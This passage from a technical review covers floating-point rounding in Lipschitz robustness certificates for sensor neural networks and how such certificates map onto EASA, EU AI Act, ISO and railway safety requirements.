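| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The corrected certifier rejected all the known counterexamples. It takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or up to 16 with measurements. Murray also moved most of Gram iteration from exact fractions to float64 with a bound on the rounding error, which cut the time to compute the photograph network's bounds from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. In float64, the correction did not remove any certificates.

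The large loss on photographs comes from input vectors with a large norm combined with a small radius. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input, while the change that the certificate must cover grows only with the radius. The input's norm plus the radius is about 207 times the radius for photographs and 35 times for characters. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. Sensor data with a large constant offset, such as raw infrared intensities, would have the same problem unless preprocessing removes the offset.

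GPUPoly, the only other public verifier Murray found that handles float32 rounding in networks of this size, lost more certified accuracy. Its score on clothing images fell from 49.4% to 17.5%, even in a version that undercounts the rounding.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the device, with its actual number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems written in C, the usual language of microcontrollers.

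One category contains 18 small 1-Lipschitz networks with two to four inputs and two layers of 4 to 24 neurons. Each network comes with six claims that its output stays below some limit when every input varies by up to 0.1. Three of the claims follow from the Lipschitz bound, and random testing had already refuted the other three. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time for each of the 108 claims.

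| Verifier | Correct verdicts out of 108 |
|---|---|
| CBMC | 55 |
| ESBMC | 16 |
| Pinaka | 14 |
| The other five | 0 |

No tool gave a wrong verdict in this category, but about a quarter of CBMC's definite verdicts across the whole benchmark were wrong. ESBMC made no errors, but it proved true claims only for the networks with layers of four neurons. The true claims are labelled true based on a Lipschitz bound that assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make the tightest claims false.

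Rounding can also break monotonicity, which the bearing estimator and the fire detector need. In exact arithmetic, the activation function x / (1 + |x|) never decreases as x increases. In float32, Manino and colleagues found that it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at an input about 0.000003 higher. A decrease this small matters only if the requirement has no tolerance, as in the fire detector's comparison with the score at s = 1.

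The result can also depend on the order of additions. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that behave normally during verification but not on a particular processor. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect this. Murray's error bound holds for any order of additions, so it covers these differences if the engineer knows the number format.

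### Low-precision sensor hardware

Sensors often run networks on small processors that use short number formats to save memory and power. For float16, u is 1/2,048, so nu = 0.5 for a layer that reads a window of 1,024 samples. Murray's bounds are useful only when nu is far below 1, and no certificates were left for any of the tested networks in float16. Many accelerators reduce the error by multiplying in float16 but adding in float32, a case Murray leaves to future work.

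Some systems also replace extremely small results with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32. Murray derived slightly larger error terms that cover this, but has not yet verified them in Rocq.

Many embedded networks use 8-bit integers instead, which shrinks a 32-bit model to a quarter of its size. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that rounding the values passed between layers causes larger errors than rounding the weights, and that rounding both causes the largest errors. Rounded weights are easy to handle in a certificate because an engineer can compute L from them directly, but rounding the values between layers requires an error term like Murray's.

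Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers are evenly spaced, as promising because its rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums also don't depend on the order of addition, as long as they don't overflow.

The error term can still be large. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the processor rounds every neuron's output to one of 256 levels between −1 and 1. Each output is off by at most 0.0039, so each layer adds an error of length at most √128 × 0.0039 = 0.044, and all eight add at most 0.35. The gap between two scores can be wrong by 0.5 at the received input and by another 0.5 at the disturbed one. With scores of 2.1 and 0.7, allowing for both errors reduces the margin from 1.4 to 0.4 and the certified radius from 0.99 to 0.28.

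With 16-bit values the rounding error is 256 times smaller, and the radius is 0.987. Both figures assume that every value stays between −1 and 1, which the engineer has to prove for all inputs within the radius.

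## What safety rules ask of a sensor network

A certificate that includes Murray's rounding terms describes the network that actually runs on the sensor's processor. How far it helps to get a product approved depends on what the authorities want a developer to show. Their texts make five kinds of demand:

1. The output stays stable when the input changes slightly.
2. The system performs well enough across its operating domain.
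3. Dangerous failures are rare enough.
4. The system has no unintended behaviour.
5. The delivered hardware and software behave like the model that the engineers verified.

A sensitivity bound addresses the first demand directly. Most texts combine that demand with several of the others, and some of the most relevant were still drafts in December 2026.

### EASA's objectives for machine learning

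The most detailed list is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA already bases special conditions for early applicants on it, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins. For now, EASA accepts no machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

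Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, adding reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with nobody present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. The rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was expected in 2026, but the list of recent work that EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September includes only the first.

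Objective LM-12 of Issue 02 is the closest match for a Lipschitz certificate. EASA wants applicants to verify the "stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The constituent is the part of the system that contains the network, and ODD is aviation's term for the operating domain. Stability is verified against disturbances expected in service, such as sensor noise, and their size should be representative of the domain.

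For a network that outputs a quantity, one global bound can meet this objective because it holds for every possible input, including the edge and corner cases that EASA mentions. Most other formal methods cannot cover every input. In a neighbouring objective on robustness, EASA calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations".

No classifier can meet LM-12 as written if readings can pass smoothly from one class to another, as they do when a bearing wears out. The applicant therefore has to specify for which readings the classification may be unstable and what the system does with them.

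Robustness in adverse conditions is a separate objective, LM-13. EASA's examples are snow and fog, inputs from outside the operating domain, and adversarial inputs. A certificate can cover adversarial changes within its radius, but the other examples are harder to cover. The *MLEAP Final Report*, written by a research consortium for EASA, distinguishes changes to an image's pixels, to its objects, to the scene and to the whole scenario. A norm measures pixel changes well, but an image with a new object or a different scene can be very far from the original in any norm.

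EASA also uses the word "stability" for a property of the learning algorithm, which L does not describe. Objective LM-11 concerns how much the trained network changes if someone replaces some of the training data or starts from different random weights.

### Performance, generalization and implementation

Stability is only part of what EASA calls learning assurance. According to the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, the developer must show that the component "satisfies the applicable requirements at a specified level of performance", generalizes, and is robust.

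For performance, Issue 02 calls for an evaluation that covers all pairs of operating-domain parameters. Suppose engineers divide each of 20 parameters, such as temperature and visibility, into 10 bands. There are then 190 pairs of parameters with 100 combinations each, or 19,000 in total. Each test covers 190 of these combinations, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all, while a full grid would need 10²⁰ tests. But testing pairs can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog, low sun and a worn detector.

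The test data must also cover the whole domain with the necessary completeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, which divides the parameter space into small boxes and checks the data density and the model's stability in each. The paper adds that completeness becomes much harder to show as the number of dimensions grows. The covering argument failed for 20 bearing inputs for the same reason.

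Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error rate in development and the one in service. EASA gives a classical example:

gap < √( (d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ).

Here N is the number of training samples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern that type of network can fit. With d = 100,000, a million samples and δ = 5%, the gap could be as large as 0.55, so a network that errs on 1% of samples in training might err on 56% in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion samples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the network's complexity. With 15,000 independent test samples, a standard bound of that kind gives 95% confidence that the true error rate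 is at most 0.01 above the measured one.

A small L does not replace those samples. Some generalization bounds use norms of the weights, as does the product bound on L, but the MLEAP consortium warns that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalization. Lowering such a measure can therefore accompany a larger generalization gap.

After training, engineers convert the network for the aircraft's processor, often using shorter number formats. Objective IMP-06 requires evidence that this "has not adversely altered the defined model properties", and EASA expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal methods, to provide it. Applicants then have to verify stability again on the converted network. Murray's analysis of rounding is well suited to this because it shows how much of the certified radius remains in a given number format. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024),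 in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call preserving performance guarantees during this step a fundamental requirement. They add that any guarantee for unseen data assumes that inputs come from the distribution identified during development.

EASA wants the system to monitor this in service and to report a confidence level for each output. The certified radius takes only one run of the network to compute, but it can be large even when the output is wrong, so it is not a reliable measure of confidence.

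### ED-324 and the American approach

EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE are jointly developing an industry standard for meeting such objectives, known as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to establish "industrial best practices" for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

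The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, and the working group meets on 7 December (EUROCAE's *WG-114*). The accompanying reports with supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. An applicant in December 2026 therefore cannot yet cite a published version.

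The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on the evidence with each applicant in a document called an issue paper and plans to standardize later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a low-criticality function in which the pilot always makes the decision. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results against the accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA approved the resulting method of compliance.

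One reason for negotiating new evidence is that code coverage, the usual measure of software testing, fails for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of the code, but in a network every neuron takes part in every calculation to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Work that the FAA supported before its AI programme offers a more general way to organize evidence. Specialists from authorities, industry and NASA looked for what existing assurance standards have in common, and reduced it to three overarching properties:

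- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour, "under foreseeable operating conditions".
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require "has no unacceptable impact".

The properties are a framework for argument, not a regulation. If the defined behaviour limits how far noise may move the output, proving that limit with a Lipschitz bound gives evidence of correctness for that one clause. It gives no evidence of intent, because a precise limit can still be wrong. For example, the flight-time predictor had to be less sensitive to distance than real aircraft are.

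Innocuity is the hardest property to show for any neural network, because nobody can tell which weights are needed to meet a requirement and which are not. A Lipschitz bound excludes one kind of unintended behaviour, in which a hidden pattern switches the decision while changing the input by less than the certified radius. It does not exclude unintended behaviour that varies smoothly with the input, such as the radar networks' use of overall speed to recognize walking.

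*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, notes that it is still uncertain in the United States how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Products sold in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

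Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. A heart monitor could fall under this rule as a medical device. For aircraft, cars and trains, the requirements apply through each sector's own rules instead. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

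The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original text applies Article 15 to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 and to the Act's separate list of other high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A manufacturer has to check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

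The article contains no number, norm or test method. A certified radius is good evidence on adversarial inputs because it holds against every attack within that radius, including attacks not yet invented. Providers need labelled data to support the accuracy they declare. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) separates verification, which concerns the product, from validation, which concerns whether the product fits its intended purpose. A Lipschitz certificate is a form of verification. The paper also calls for providers to update their safety case when they retrain a model or when operating conditions shift. Engineers have to compute a new L after retraining. If only the conditions shift, L is still valid, but they have to measure the disturbances again.

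Sensors on industrial machines also come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Control systems must withstand "intended and unintended external influences", including foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. If a control system has self-evolving behaviour, it must not make the machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear how this wording applies to a network whose weights are frozen before delivery.

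The limit on movement space applies to the command itself rather than its sensitivity, so interval or linear bound propagation addresses it more directly than a Lipschitz bound does.

### Standards for sensors and vehicles

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard that best fits Lipschitz certificates. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The properties it covers include stability (whether the output stays the same over a set of inputs) and sensitivity (how much the output varies), but it sets no threshold for either. ISO's vocabulary for AI defines robustness more broadly, as the ability of a system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The classifier that always answers "healthy" satisfies even this definition, because it performs equally poorly in all circumstances. The required level of performance therefore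 has to be specified separately.

For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as a fault-free radar that loses a pedestrian's echo beside a truck's. The manufacturer must show the "absence of unreasonable risk" from such insufficiencies in situations the engineers know about and, as far as possible, in those they do not. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification rather than a full standard, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It addresses "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements that could make the vehicle behave unsafely. A stability proof can support an argument that noise will not cause a wrong output, but it does not help with a broken memory chip or an object that the network fails to recognize in a clean reading.

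IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) covers sensors that protect people near machinery. The developer has to show that the sensor detects what it should, and that it does so dependably under the environmental influences in its specification. These requirements concern the detection of people and objects, so no value of L can satisfy them. But the required tests can measure how far dust, rain or stray light moves the network's input, which a certificate does not.

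The table sets the five demands against a Lipschitz or quadratic-constraint certificate.

| Demand | Examples | What a certificate does | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under small changes | LM-12, ISO/IEC 24029-2, part of Article 15 | meets it for output quantities; for classifiers, meets it only where the radius is large enough | the size of real disturbances and a justified tolerance |
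| Performance across the operating domain | LM-16, Article 15, ISO 21448, IEC TS 62998-1 | supports it by extending a correct test result to nearby inputs | true answers, and a limit on how they change between tests |
| Tolerable rate of dangerous failure | railway integrity levels, residual risk in ISO 21448 | leaves it untouched, unless frequencies are available | how often situations occur and how often the output is wrong |
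| Absence of unintended behaviour | innocuity, Machinery Regulation | excludes changes of decision within the radius | a specification of forbidden behaviour, and tests or proofs for it |
| Correct implementation | IMP-06, overarching correctness | supports it if the bound includes rounding | checks of the code, preprocessing and hardware |

Quadratic constraints can provide slightly more evidence than the table suggests when they include the direction of a change. For example, a proof that a fire detector's score rises with intensity is evidence about the detector's intended behaviour as well as its stability.

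### A hazard rate for driverless freight trains

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) examines the third demand for a freight train that runs without staff on open tracks and must detect obstacles by itself. The target is safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four levels in railway standards, and a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

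Their design allows a trained neural network only in the obstacle detector. Conventional software handles train protection and control, and engineers can certify it under existing railway standards. For the detector, the design relies on ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous systems. The detector consists of three modules with two channels each. If the three modules give inconsistent results, the train falls back to a safe state.

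Statistical tests estimate the probability that a trained network makes a dangerous classification error. To justify that these tests cover the network, the method analyzes the network's layers and divides the possible images into classes whose members the network treats alike. A probabilistic model of the whole detector converts the error probability into a hazard rate. Unmeasured values can remain as variables in the model, so engineers can see how much each one affects the hazard rate.

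Peleska and colleagues conclude that, at speeds up to 120 km/h, such a detector could already meet the target with cameras alone. For faster trains, they found no published failure probabilities that were reliable enough. They call the certification analysis a thought experiment, and the result depends on the modules failing independently.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what goes into such a rate. Suppose a train meets an obstacle d times per hour, and each module misses an obstacle with probability p. A collision threatens only if all three miss it. If they fail independently, the hazard rate is

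h = d × p³.

If an obstacle appears once every 100 hours and p = 2%, h is 0.01 × 0.000008 = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just under the limit.

This calculation does not use the Lipschitz constant L, and the hazard rate cannot be computed from L and the certified radii alone. Suppose we swap the two outputs of each of the three networks, so that each reports "clear" when it used to report "obstacle" and the reverse. L, the margins and the certified radii stay the same, but each module now misses 98% of obstacles. The hazard rate becomes 0.01 × 0.98³ = 0.0094 per hour, or one dangerous failure about every 106 hours, which is more than 100,000 times the original rate. A formula that uses only L and the radii would give the same hazard rate for both detectors.

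The frequency d is just as necessary. On a line where people and animals cross ten times as often, the original detector has a hazard rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and misses the target, although the networks and certificates are unchanged.

With data on both quantities, a certificate can improve the result. Suppose tests show that each module misses 2% of obstacles, 1.5% even in a clean image and 0.5% only because of noise. If engineers retrain the networks so that the certified radius exceeds the noise at every correctly classified obstacle, without adding other errors, the noise-induced misses disappear and the hazard rate falls to 0.01 × 0.015³ = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The certificate guarantees that these misses are eliminated, but measurements are needed to establish that they made up 0.5%.

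Independence between the modules matters more than either part. Suppose one miss in 100 has a cause that affects all three modules, such as dense fog in front of three cameras. This adds 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the hazard rate, bringing it to 20 times the limit. A certificate can rule out small shared disturbances as a common cause, but not dense fog, which changes the whole image. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding units that use other technologies, such as radar, lidar or infrared, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

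Testing can hardly replace the assumption that the modules fail independently. If a module detects 150 random obstacles without a miss, its miss probability is below 2% with 95% confidence. To show directly that the combined miss probability is below 0.000008, the whole detector would have to detect about 375,000 obstacles without a miss. At one obstacle in 100 hours, that is 37.5 million hours of driving.

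The vote also causes unnecessary stops, which the hazard rate does not include. If each module independently reports a false obstacle once in 100 hours, the train stops without reason about three times in 100 hours. A railway company has to set a limit on these stops as well.

### Proving stability or proving a requirement

Engineers disagree about how much weight a proof of stability deserves. Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues at Thales want engineers to set a Lipschitz target before training. Their view is represented in standardization, since Fateh Kaakai co-chairs the group writing ED-324, according to EUROCAE.

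The case for this position is that testing a finished network can miss the inputs that matter, as the attacks on the micro-Doppler radar networks showed. A proof covers every input change within its radius. It is also available before the first flight, when there are no service data, and does not require guessing which inputs will be common.

The opposing view is that robustness has no meaning until someone has stated what the system must do. The wildfire detector's clients took this view when they asked for proofs about stronger fires instead of slight perturbations. EASA leans the same way, since it lets the applicant set the acceptable level of stability and expects that level to depend on the use case. In the Airbus stress-prediction study, some limits may have been too tight for even a perfect network to meet, which is a risk when limits aren't based on what the system must do.

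In its strictest form, the second position calls for checking the network against the right answer for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers this check for networks that have to reproduce a known policy. It observes that formal verification gives strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has applied it to full agreement with the policy across a complete, discretized input space. Such a check is possible in principle for a function like the cruising-altitude advice, where a slower algorithm already supplies the correct answers. Radar and lidar have no such algorithm, so stability may be one of the few properties of their networks that can be proved for every input.

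The second position is stronger on what counts as evidence of safety, because every text above ties its requirements to an intended function, a level of performance or a risk. Proofs are still useful when a requirement is specific, such as "If vibration readings are off by up to 2%, the estimated bearing life shall change by at most 20 hours." A maintenance engineer can defend or dispute that requirement, and a Lipschitz bound can prove that the network meets it for every bearing in the fleet. "The network shall be robust" is too vague to prove.
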